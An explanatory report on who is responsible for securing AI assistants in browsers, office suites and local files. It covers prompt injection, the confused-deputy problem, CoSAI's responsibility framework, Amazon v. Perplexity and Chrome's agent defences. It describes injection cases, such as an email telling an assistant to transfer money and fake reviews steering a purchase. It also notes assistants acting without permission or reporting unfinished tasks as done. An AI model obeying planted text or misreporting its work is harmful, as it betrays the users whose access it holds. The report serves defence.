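# Shared responsibility for AI assistants in browsers, office suites and local files: permissions and prompt injection

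## What integrated assistants can reach and how prompt injection works

An integrated assistant is an AI product that reads and acts inside software a person already uses, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a folder of documents. It opens mail, fills in forms and saves files with its user's access, whereas a chatbot answers questions in its own window. This saves work, but it also creates a security problem because text the assistant reads, perhaps written by a stranger, can change what it does with that access. The company that trains the model, the company that builds the product, the employer's administrators, the user and the websites involved can each help reduce this risk, and a stated division of security duties among them is called shared responsibility.

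### Where the assistants work

Gemini in Chrome, a current example of a browser assistant, has an auto browse feature that clicks buttons, fills in forms and moves between websites to finish a task the user has typed. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, which still labels the feature experimental, auto browse can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in.

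In the office suite, Microsoft sells Copilot Cowork, which sends email, schedules meetings, posts messages and edits documents. Microsoft's *Application card* for the product lists Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint among the services it connects to. Microsoft released it to all Microsoft 365 Copilot customers on 16 June 2026. It runs in the cloud and stays off until an administrator enables it, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). At release it ran on models from another company, Anthropic. Microsoft was still extending the product in November, according to *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026).

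Anthropic's Claude Cowork works with files on a person's own computer. Its sessions run on Anthropic's servers and reach the computer through a desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, they can reach only the folders the user has connected, with one large exception described below.

The three settings overlap more than the product names suggest. Gemini in Chrome also connects to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome*. Copilot Cowork cannot open files on a local disk, but customers in Microsoft's early-access program can let it browse the web through Edge on their own machines. Claude Cowork can use a browser and connected apps as well as folders.

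The products also change quickly. In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported its end nine months later. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed users to the company's desktop app and a Chrome extension. Researchers tested Atlas heavily while it was available, so a good deal of the published evidence on browser assistants concerns a retired product whose functions continue in other software.

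### A loop with four parts

Engineers call products of this kind agents. Anthropic, in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to achieve what the user wants, rather than following a fixed script as older automation did. The agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and adjusts the plan, then repeats the process until the task is done or it needs an answer from the user.

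Anthropic's example is a request to submit the receipts from a business trip. The assistant transcribes each photo, identifies the vendor and amount, assigns a category and files the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the assistant, which does not know the cap, may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If the user agrees, it reads the policy and adjusts its plan to follow the rules. Fetching the policy is harmless here, but it shows the danger, which is that a document opened during a task can change what the assistant does next.

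Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, describes the same loop in a browser. Software around the model converts the current page into a form the model can read, the model returns an action such as a click or typing, and the software carries it out. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, point out that the agent keeps a history of its instructions, observations and replies, so data from one website may remain available to it after it moves to another.

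Anthropic divides an agent into four parts:

- The **model** supplies the reasoning.
- The **harness** is what surrounds the model. Anthropic describes it as the instructions and guardrails the model works under, and in practice it includes the software that passes content to the model and carries out its actions. In the receipts example, a rule in the harness might forbid any claim without the user's confirmation.
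- **Tools** are the services the model can use, such as a mailbox or the expense system. Without them it could read a receipt but not file it.
- The **environment** is where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems lie within its reach. The same agent has different data in front of it on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

Anthropic argues that policy discussion focuses too much on the model, since attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. The company has an interest in this view, which spreads the work beyond the model maker. Copilot Cowork still supports the view, because Anthropic trains the model, Microsoft builds the harness, and the customer's administrators and employees decide much of what the assistant can access.

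### Three routes to a person's data

Signed-in sessions give an assistant access to accounts with the least action from the user. When a person signs in to a website, the browser stores cookies and sends them with later requests to identify the requests as that person's. An assistant working in the same browser sends the same cookies, and the website, as Hossen notes, detects a valid session. The user signed in earlier for their own purposes and doesn't have to grant the assistant any further access. Google warns that Gemini in Chrome can use sites even when the user has not connected the related apps to Gemini, so declining to connect an app does not by itself keep the assistant out of an account that is open in the browser. Without an existing session, an assistant may have to wait for the user to sign in. For example, Gemini Spark, another Google assistant, can work in either the user's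 own Chrome or a separate remote browser. In the remote browser, a task stops when a website requires a sign-in and waits for the user to take over.

A connector lets an assistant read or act in another service with the user's authorization. The user normally sets one up on a consent screen, commonly under a standard called OAuth. The request specifies the application, the account, and the scope, which is the range of data and actions requested. Approval persists after the session ends. A connector can give narrower access than a session, because its scope can exclude some data or actions, such as sending mail.

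Copilot Cowork's access to Microsoft 365 itself is not narrower in this way. Microsoft uses the word "connector" only for links to services outside the suite. Within it, according to Microsoft's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations*, a training unit from the preview period, the product acts as the user, with the user's sign-in and permissions. The assistant therefore cannot open a file that is closed to the employee, but this limit is loose in any company where employees can open far more than they need.

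The remaining route is through folders the user connects to the assistant. In Claude Cowork, the assistant can read, write and, with permission, delete files in a connected folder. Any file it opens through the desktop app goes to Anthropic's servers for processing. In computer use, a mode in which the assistant takes screenshots and operates the screen directly, it can also open, change or delete files outside the connected folders through apps the user has approved. Anthropic warns that this mode has no sandbox, an isolated environment that would limit what the assistant can reach.

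### Direct and indirect prompt injection

This access becomes a problem because of how the products feed text to a model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C traces prompt injection to developers putting their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treating the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two.

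In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters hostile instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the system plants instructions in something it will later process. David C's example is a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening software approves it. Google says websites, emails, documents and multimedia can carry these instructions, which may be invisible to the user but readable by the agent.

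Indirect prompt injection matters more than direct injection for integrated assistants. Users gain little by tricking their own assistant because they already have the access it uses, but a stranger with no access may gain control of the whole account by getting a message into the inbox.

Confusing data with commands is an old problem in computing. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection with the early telephone network, which carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a whistle could work as a command. Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. In SQL injection, text from a web form runs as a database command. Parameterized queries prevent this because the programmer fixes the command in advance and the database engine treats whatever the visitor types as data.

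A language model has no obvious place to make such a division. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are small units of text, and predicts the next token from all of them. The developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email arrive in the same form and go through the same computation. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions from certain sources, mark outside content as data, or run detectors over it. David C regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology itself does not make. Filters for known hostile phrases fare worst, since an attacker can reword without limit. In Hossen's experiments, for example, the planted text read like a routine workflow note and never told the agent to disregard its task.

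David C concludes from how models work that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. This gives good reason to expect that some attacks will get through, but finding out how many requires measurement.

Anthropic names two conditions for a successful prompt injection attack: the assistant can read information from outside the sources its user trusts, and it can take actions that could compromise that user. Removing either one makes an attack harder, but much useful work requires both. An assistant that handles correspondence, for example, must read messages from strangers and be able to reply.

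### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. To collect statistics on how people used it, the company gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing records.

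Customers could also tell the compiler where to write optional debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler had permission to write in that directory. It did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file in that directory, but some people might have legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and its caller's, and being unable to state which one it was using. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file,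 which the customer did not have.

An assistant that reads a malicious email is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's analysis. Anthropic describes a user who asks for a summary of the inbox, where one message contains an instruction to transfer money to the attacker. The user has given the assistant authority over certain accounts. The sender has no authority over them but can use the email to tell the assistant what to do. If the assistant follows the instruction and can make payments, the bank receives a request that looks like the user's own. Hossen applies Hardy's analysis to browser agents, which use the authority of the user's session to act on an object the page designates, without any check that the authority was meant for that object.

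The comparison slightly understates the risk from an assistant. Hardy's customer could choose only a file name for an operation the compiler already performed, whereas someone who writes a hostile email can also propose the operation. The compiler was also ordinary code, so engineers could rewrite it to keep its two authorities separate. Because a language model can't be fixed this way, David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, which are checks in ordinary code that injected text cannot override, to limit what a misled system can do.

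### Least privilege and the same-origin policy

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Hardy's compiler needed one statistics file but could write to an entire directory, which UT Austin's lecture *Confused Deputy* calls "too much ambient authority". The principle is easy to apply to folders. Anthropic suggests a dedicated working folder, and Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* advises users to connect only what the task needs and to keep passwords and financial records elsewhere. The principle is harder to apply to email. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose its privileged tools, which is safe but rules out much of what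 people want from it. Signed-in sessions are also a poor fit for the principle, because the website gives the assistant the same access as the user, and only the browser or the product can restrict it.

The same-origin policy in browsers stops a script on one origin from reading data that belongs to another. Two pages share an origin only if their web addresses have the same scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. A malicious site in one tab therefore cannot read a bank's page in another, even if it embeds the bank's page in a frame. The policy still lets users move data themselves, for example by copying an account number from one site and pasting it into another. A browser agent does this automatically when it reads on one origin and types on another, possibly because of instructions in a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*,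 examined seven browsers with such agents and concluded that in several of them the policy is now only as strong as the agent's defenses against prompt injection. In a University of Washington article, Roesner called this "a big step back for browser security" after 30 years of building up the policy.

### Harm without an attacker

Data can also cross between origins when nobody has planted text for the agent to read. Wang and colleagues built pages that displayed a second page, from a different origin, inside a frame. They then gave BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, innocent tasks, such as summarizing the whole page and typing the summary into a text box on it. In every run, the agent copied data from the framed page into the outer one. This result is specific to that layout. When the agent visited two separate pages in turn, also without planted text, the researchers saw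 no such transfer.

Assistants also make ordinary mistakes that don't depend on a special layout. Google warns that Gemini in Chrome may click the wrong link, order something without permission, put the wrong quantity in a cart or report a task as finished when it is not. Microsoft lists ambiguous or overly broad instructions as a cause of actions the user did not intend. Anthropic notes that when Claude works across its Excel and PowerPoint add-ins, it may carry data from one application to the other without an explicit request. In some of these cases the assistant misreads the task, while in others it understands the task but does more than the user wanted.

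Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask when a situation is ambiguous. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more. These figures come from the company's own research, which counted the questions without assessing them, so they don't show how often Claude failed to ask when it should have. Detectors for malicious text can't catch those failures because there is no malicious text to find. Limiting an assistant to a narrower folder or a smaller scope reduces the damage that either an attacker or a misunderstanding can cause.

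## Published divisions of responsibility

Somebody has to limit the folders and permission scopes an AI assistant can use, and several companies and industry groups have published documents that divide this work. Most of them start from the cloud computing rule that the provider secures the service and the customer secures its own use of it.

The division of responsibility depends on what the customer buys, and a customer that builds less has less to secure. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computing power and runs its own software on it. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider adds tools and ready-made models, and the customer uses them to build an application. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer gets a finished product.

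### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI divides a system into three layers. The AI platform is the infrastructure that runs the model, together with the training data and the settings that shape the model's behavior. Its operator must filter harmful input to the model and harmful output from it. The AI application is the product people use, which may be a simple chat window or an assistant that draws on company files. Its maker must inspect the content that goes into the model's prompt and the application's exchanges with plugins, data connectors and other AI applications. AI usage covers what people do with the product. Security at this layer relies on familiar controls over accounts, devices and data, plus user training and an acceptable use policy.

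Microsoft's general rule is that whoever performs a task also secures it, although a provider may give the customer some controls as settings. Microsoft is therefore responsible for the platform and the application in a finished product such as Copilot. Its *Artificial Intelligence overview* lists plugin governance and safety systems among Microsoft's duties. The customer must manage identities and access, classify and protect its data, train its users, work out which laws apply and make sure people review the assistant's output.

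Two of the customer's duties, managing access and reviewing output, are harder than they look. Copilot can open whatever the employee can open, so managing access means correcting years of overly broad file sharing, which Microsoft's safety systems don't do for the customer. Reviewing output makes sense for the Copilot described in Microsoft's overview, where the process ends by showing the user a filtered answer. But when an assistant sends an email itself, the user can review it in time only if the product waits for that review before sending.

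Microsoft also says it emphasizes user behavior more than it would for ordinary software because users greatly influence what a generative system produces. Indirect prompt injection weakens that reason, because the influence then comes from a stranger whose text the user may never have read.

Microsoft advises organizations to start with finished products and build their own only when those don't meet their needs, because a finished product leaves them the least to design and secure. Microsoft sells such products, but the advice follows from the cloud rule.

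### The Coalition for Secure AI's layers and roles

The most detailed published division is in the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 26 May. CoSAI wrote it partly to fill gaps in three-layer models such as Microsoft's, which in its view do not address the boundaries of agents, the governance of training data or employees' unsanctioned use of AI.

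CoSAI uses five layers. AI Business and Usage covers an organization's policies and its industry's regulations. AI Information covers data, including what agents retrieve and remember. AI Application and AI Platform roughly match Microsoft's layers of the same names, and AI Model Provider covers training and supplying the model. Requirements start in the business layer and pass down to the others. For example, a hospital's regulatory obligations create requirements for the application it buys and the model inside it.

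Eight roles, which CoSAI calls personas, carry out the work. One company can hold several of them.

| Role | Main security duties |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Test the model, document its weaknesses and disclose vulnerabilities |
| AI model serving | Run the model in isolation and check what goes in and out |
| AI platform provider | Secure the infrastructure and supply tools for managing identity and access |
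| Agentic platform and framework provider | Provide sandboxing and take the primary responsibility for safety controls on tools |
| Application developer | Validate input, filter output, manage user access and support the controls on tools |
| Data provider | Check the quality and origin of data and protect privacy |
| AI system governance | Set security rules and acceptable risk, and plan for incidents |
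| AI system users | Follow use policies, report anomalies and limit the data they enter |

In Copilot Cowork, Anthropic is the model provider, and Microsoft is at least the application developer and the agentic provider. The customer's administrators and risk officers handle governance, and its employees are the users. No role on the list covers the website an assistant visits or the stranger whose email it reads. CoSAI describes a data provider as supplying data to model providers or developers, for instance by licensing a dataset, and the owner of a web page has made no such arrangement.

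CoSAI distinguishes the responsible party, which does the work, from the accountable party, which answers for it. For plugins and data connections, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable and the user's organization responsible. An administrator who switches on a connector is therefore doing part of the work, but the developer answers for the connection.

### Accountability at different levels of autonomy

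Accountability for an agent's behavior also depends on how independently it works. CoSAI adapts its scale of independence from SAE International's levels of driving automation, which run from no automation to a car that needs no driver.

| Level | The person's part | CoSAI's example | Accountable for the agent's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Does everything | Search | User or organization |
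| 1: Human-initiated | Starts each action | Code completion | User or organization |
| 2: Human-approved | Reviews and approves plans | Document drafting | Application developer |
| 3: Human-supervised | Monitors actively | Automated testing | Application developer |
| 4: Human-on-loop | Handles exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agentic provider |
| 5: Full autonomy | Reviews afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agentic provider |

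At levels 0 and 1, a person starts every operation, so that person or the organization is responsible for it. The application developer only has to ensure that the interface supports an informed decision. At level 2, the developer must build a working approval process. At level 3, the developer must enforce guardrails, and the agentic provider supplies monitoring tools. At levels 4 and 5, the developer and the agentic provider are both accountable, while the organization remains responsible for the limits it set and its plans to intervene. For level 5, CoSAI recommends contract clauses that make the agentic provider accountable for decisions spanning several domains.

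CoSAI moves accountability to the developer at the step from level 1 to level 2, where a person approves a plan written by the agent. This is surprising, because approving a plan might seem to make the person responsible for it. The reasoning is plausible, though, because the person's control now depends on what the approval screen shows, and the developer designs that screen.

Integrated assistants are hard to place on the scale because one product can work at several levels. In Claude's apps, according to Anthropic, users can set each kind of action to always allowed, allowed with approval, or blocked. A user could require approval for invitations while letting the assistant read the calendar freely. If the user later stops requiring approval, the assistant moves up the scale, and accountability may shift too, although no company has agreed to anything new. CoSAI tells organizations to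 record the level of every agent at level 3 or above and to review the record each quarter. That schedule suits an agent with fixed settings much better than one whose users can change them mid-task.

### One incident and four accountable parties

CoSAI's central principle is "exactly one accountable party per activity", which it hopes will stop blame-shifting after incidents. A good test of this principle is CoSAI's own example of prompt injection, in which an attack gets past a customer-service chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal information from a connected database.

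The model provider is accountable for how easily prompt injection can mislead the base model, and it must disclose known weaknesses in the model card, a public description of the model. The platform provider is accountable for infrastructure protections that limit how far the damage spreads, such as keeping one customer's processes apart from another's. The application developer is accountable for guardrails, input validation and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data. The organization that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could access and maintaining incident procedures.

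Four parties answer for one leak, so the principle holds only if each answers for a different activity, as CoSAI intends. Investigators should ask which layer's controls failed and who must repair each of them, rather than whose fault the incident was. This helps in practice because a leak of this kind usually requires several controls to fail, and repairing one leaves the others broken.

However, the activities overlap at the database. The organization defines which data the chatbot may access, and the developer builds the controls that enforce that definition. If the organization wrote a clear definition and the developer ignored it, the developer is clearly at fault. If the organization never wrote one, the developer can say it had nothing to enforce, and the organization can reply that no competent developer would connect a public chatbot to personal records. Both have a point, so the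 dispute that CoSAI wants to end remains unresolved.

CoSAI departs from the principle elsewhere too. It holds the developer and the agentic provider jointly accountable at levels 4 and 5, and its summary of the evidence needed for each layer names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. Some sharing is probably unavoidable in agents, because one harmful action may depend on both a model that followed the wrong instruction and a tool that carried it out.

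A separate table in the framework assigns accountability for each kind of text that enters a model. In a finished product, the customer is accountable for what the user types; the application developer for the system's instructions, the agent's planning prompts and retrieved documents; and the model provider for built-in safety prompts. On PaaS, the customer and provider share accountability for retrieved documents, and on rented infrastructure the customer alone is accountable for them.

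This table matters more for integrated assistants than the chatbot example does. Suppose Copilot Cowork reads a stranger's email, is misled by it, and sends out a confidential file. If the email counts as a retrieved document, Microsoft would be responsible for it as the developer of a finished product, even though neither Microsoft nor the customer wrote it. The employer would still be responsible for leaving the file accessible to an employee who didn't need it. The employee would be responsible only for the original request.

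### Anthropic's range from service account to employee

Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, reaches a different result for the employee. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote the guide, published on 17 July, to advise other companies' security chiefs on approving agents. The guide sorts agents by the identity they use.

The range runs from agents with their own service accounts to agents that use an employee's credentials. A service account belongs to no human and has only the access needed for a single job, such as sorting support tickets. Clinton puts Claude Cowork among the agents that use an employee's credentials, and writes that the person at the keyboard is "accountable for the outcome", as for anything else done with those credentials. Other agents fall between the two and carry a person's delegated identity into systems the person is not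 watching. Clinton concedes that accountability for these agents "gets ambiguous", and warns that incidents become impossible to explain as a result.

Clinton and CoSAI may be addressing different questions, since an employer can hold an employee accountable for using a tool carelessly and the vendor accountable for a faulty tool. But Clinton's rule, read alone, makes the employee accountable for an action triggered by a stranger's email, whereas CoSAI makes the developer accountable for an agent with approvals or guardrails. A company that adopts both documents would need to specify which applies when the assistant follows planted instructions.

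Clinton also says that everything Anthropic deploys sits at one end of the range or the other, but this is hard to maintain for Cowork. The same guide says Cowork runs increasingly in the cloud, and its sessions can act through connectors. An employee who starts a long task and goes to a meeting has delegated an identity to an agent in systems that nobody is watching, which is how Clinton describes the ambiguous middle.

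The guide contains technical controls meant to limit what such agents do, including records that let investigators distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The organization still has to decide who is responsible for those actions.

An organization's approval of an agent can become out of date when the underlying model changes, as happened at Anthropic. The company runs an agent under a service account to help with incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025, Anthropic replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During a later incident, the agent found the cause of a fault before any engineer had arrived, then asked another agent that could write code for a fix. A human reviewed the fix before it reached production, and Clinton counts this as a success for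 limits on access. But the agent had still done something that Anthropic's reviewers did not foresee when they approved it, even though it stayed within its permissions. Customers of a finished product face the same problem with less warning if the vendor decides when to change the model.

### Duties that fall on users

CoSAI asks individual users only to follow policies, report anomalies and limit the data they enter, and expects them to rely on developers and providers for security controls. Its charts, however, group individuals and organizations in a single "End User/Organization" column. This causes little trouble in a company, where administrators and risk officers take the harder duties. But someone who uses a browser assistant at home has no administrator, so the duties to classify data, define an agent's limits and plan for incidents either fall on that person or go undone.

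Anthropic says its safeguards "are not a guarantee", so it encourages customers to think carefully about which tools and data they give an agent, which permissions they grant and where they let it run. In its help page on using Cowork safely, the company recommends using a dedicated folder and tells users to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to this advice when Cowork appeared in January 2026. He thought it unfair to expect non-programmers to recognize such signs.

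The objection is much stronger against watching than against preparation. Choosing a folder requires people to know what is in their own files. Spotting an injection requires them to tell a harmful step from one that is only unexpected, and assistants often take unexpected steps, such as opening an expense policy nobody mentioned. An attacker can also make planted text look like ordinary business, as Hossen did in the browser experiments, and people use these products so that they can do something else while the assistant works. Unless user studies show that people can catch attacks under these conditions, a duty to watch gives users little protection, though it may help a vendor argue afterwards that it warned them.

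### Terms of use

Contracts make some of these divisions binding. According to Microsoft's summary of its Product Terms, the company is responsible for the infrastructure, model operations and built-in safety systems of products like Copilot. Customers are responsible for appropriate use, access controls and user education. They must also follow an acceptable use policy, which forbids deliberately circumventing safety filters or trying to manipulate the hidden instructions Microsoft gives the model.

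That prohibition covers direct prompt injection by a customer. It does not bind an outsider who plants instructions in an email, because the outsider has no contract with Microsoft. The summary also leaves unclear who bears the loss when the assistant acts on such an email. Microsoft could blame the customer's access controls, and the customer could blame Microsoft's safety systems.

Websites also have terms, and an assistant in a signed-in session acts under an account whose owner has accepted them. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether the assistant's maker also needs the website's permission.

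### Amazon v. Perplexity and the consent of websites

Perplexity, an AI company, released the Comet browser in 2025. Its optional assistant can shop on Amazon at the user's direction, including inside the user's password-protected account. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates directly with Amazon.

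Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it would not allow this. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was concealing its agent's activity, and that this activity was unauthorized and violated the store's Conditions of Use. The dispute centered on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the assistant, so Amazon could not easily block the assistant while still admitting human shoppers.

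Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to address how the federal law applies to AI agents.

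The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout without Apple entering Amazon's systems. Amazon replied that Safari is passive, while Comet's assistant works autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Smith (2026) sided with Perplexity, writing for the three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Smith reasoned that the federal law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, which means a person or a company, so the assistant can only be a tool. Smith also found that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions, because the user entered them with the assistant's help.

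The judges were also cautious because the law is mainly a criminal statute, and courts resolve real ambiguities in such statutes against liability. Under Amazon's reading of the law, prosecutors might have charged ordinary shoppers with helping Perplexity to break in.

Amazon also argued that Comet created security risks for its store. Smith found the evidence limited. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's. Perplexity said that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that the company had dealt with them. This part of the opinion concerns what Amazon proved about its own store, so readers can infer little from it about the security of browser assistants in general.

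The court decided only whether Amazon's chance of winning was high enough to justify an injunction. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. It also said that a company with more control over its assistant might count as accessing a site. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

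Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' rogue actions and should set the terms on which agents enter (MLex, 2026). This argument would give websites a place in the division of responsibility, which CoSAI's eight roles do not. The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the August ruling stayed in place.

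Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violates the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

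An assistant that works as Comet did therefore probably does not need a website's consent under the federal hacking law in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. After Amazon's September filing, it was still an open question whether the assistant needs consent under contract law. The wording of the notice suggests that the customer is most exposed, because the customer accepted the Conditions of Use and, in the court's view, is also the one who accesses the site. If an assistant breaks a site's rules, the customer's account is at risk, and the customer may not know that the rules mention agents.

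### Liability for harm

CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to regulation, contracts and company policy. It cites a case in which an airline's chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay $812.02, and the customer did not have to find out which layer had failed.

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive will give some injured people a direct claim against the manufacturer. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, whether on a device or in the cloud. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not negligence. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced if an outsider, such as an attacker who exploited a weakness, also contributed to the damage. Carelessness by the injured person can reduce it, so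 warnings to users may still matter in court.

The directive covers only some of the harm that prompt injection can cause. It covers injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes data that people use for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, and neither a purely financial loss nor a breach of privacy is enough by itself. A person whose assistant deleted a folder of family photographs might have a claim, but an employer whose assistant leaked a contract would have to rely on its agreement with the vendor.

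### Evidence that a party can meet its duty

For such agreements, CoSAI recommends that organizations ask each party for evidence. A model provider should supply model cards and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack the system. For agents at levels 2 and 3, organizations should check that approvals or guardrails work, and test every quarter that a human can override the agent. For agents at levels 4 and 5, they should test the off switch every month or after each deployment.

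These records can show who accepted a duty and whether that party ran the tests, but they are less useful for judging whether it can do what it promised. An off switch can pass every test and still be useless if nobody notices the attack. Prompt injection makes this harder to judge because CoSAI's framework holds the model provider accountable for a weakness that, as David C argues, may never be completely fixed, and sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no rigorous, standardized way to compare agents' resistance to such attacks, and that companies test their own systems by their own methods. A customer with a signed agreement that makes the vendor accountable for resisting prompt injection may therefore still not know how often the product will fail.

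## Permission models as vendors describe them

A permission model is the set of rules for what an assistant may read or do. Vendors publish theirs in help pages, administrator guides and engineering posts, so customers can find out how a product is supposed to limit the assistant even if they don't know how often it will fail. How much a rule protects depends on who sets it and what enforces it. The provider, an administrator or the user may set a rule, and the assistant's own model, a second model, ordinary code or a person may enforce it. Planted text can mislead a model, or a person who sees only the model's description of a proposed action. A check in ordinary code can't be misled in this way, but it can only test for things programmers can define exactly, such as a web address or a folder.

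### Gemini in Chrome

In Chrome, the main Gemini model reads the page and proposes the next step. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls this model the planner and describes it as inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection because it reads untrusted pages. Google trains it on known attacks and uses "spotlighting", which directs the model to prefer user and system instructions over text on a page. Both measures rely on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead, so Google added checks outside it.

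A task starts when the user describes it, reviews Gemini's plan and clicks a start button. Each time the planner proposes an action, a separate AI reviewer called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, never the unfiltered page, so planted text cannot reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

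Shielding the critic from the page also deprives it of context. Parker answers that the critic has a simpler job than the planner, since it only approves or rejects actions. This is reasonable for an action far outside the task, such as opening a mailbox while shopping for a T-shirt, but less convincing for an attack that stays within the task. If a fake review steers the planner towards a particular seller's T-shirt, the critic may receive only a proposal to put a T-shirt in the cart, which is what the user asked for.

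Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. A gating function, likewise shielded from page content, selects the origins relevant to the task. Parker describes two lists for each session, one of origins the agent may only read and one of origins where it may also click and type. The browser withholds everything else from the model, including frames from unlisted origins inside a listed page. This would have stopped the transfer between framed pages that Wang and colleagues observed in BrowserOS, if the gating function had classified the framed page as irrelevant.

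Chrome enforces these lists with both code and models. The browser's code can keep unlisted content away from the planner, but a variant of the critic decides whether to add a new origin to the list. The same critic checks the destination when a page itself tries to send the agent to a new origin. Web addresses that the model writes can contain private data, so a separate check in ordinary code accepts only known, public ones.

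When Google announced the design in December 2025, it had built only a simpler version with a single list, so the agent could act on any origin it could read. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described one limit, which restricts the agent to origins relevant to the task, so it is unclear whether Google has since separated reading from acting. Neither version helps much when the hostile text is on a relevant site. Parker names user reviews as one place where planted instructions can appear, and a shop's reviews often have the same origin as its checkout.

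User approval comes next. The product asks a person to allow or refuse an action, and Chrome triggers this request in different ways. Before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, code checks the address against a list and asks the user. The agent also needs the user's permission to sign in through Google Password Manager, which never gives the model the password. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". Google uses similar wording for its current product, which "aims to ask" before it sends communications, changes data, schedules events or submits web forms. The product may also ask the user to take over when it needs to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account.

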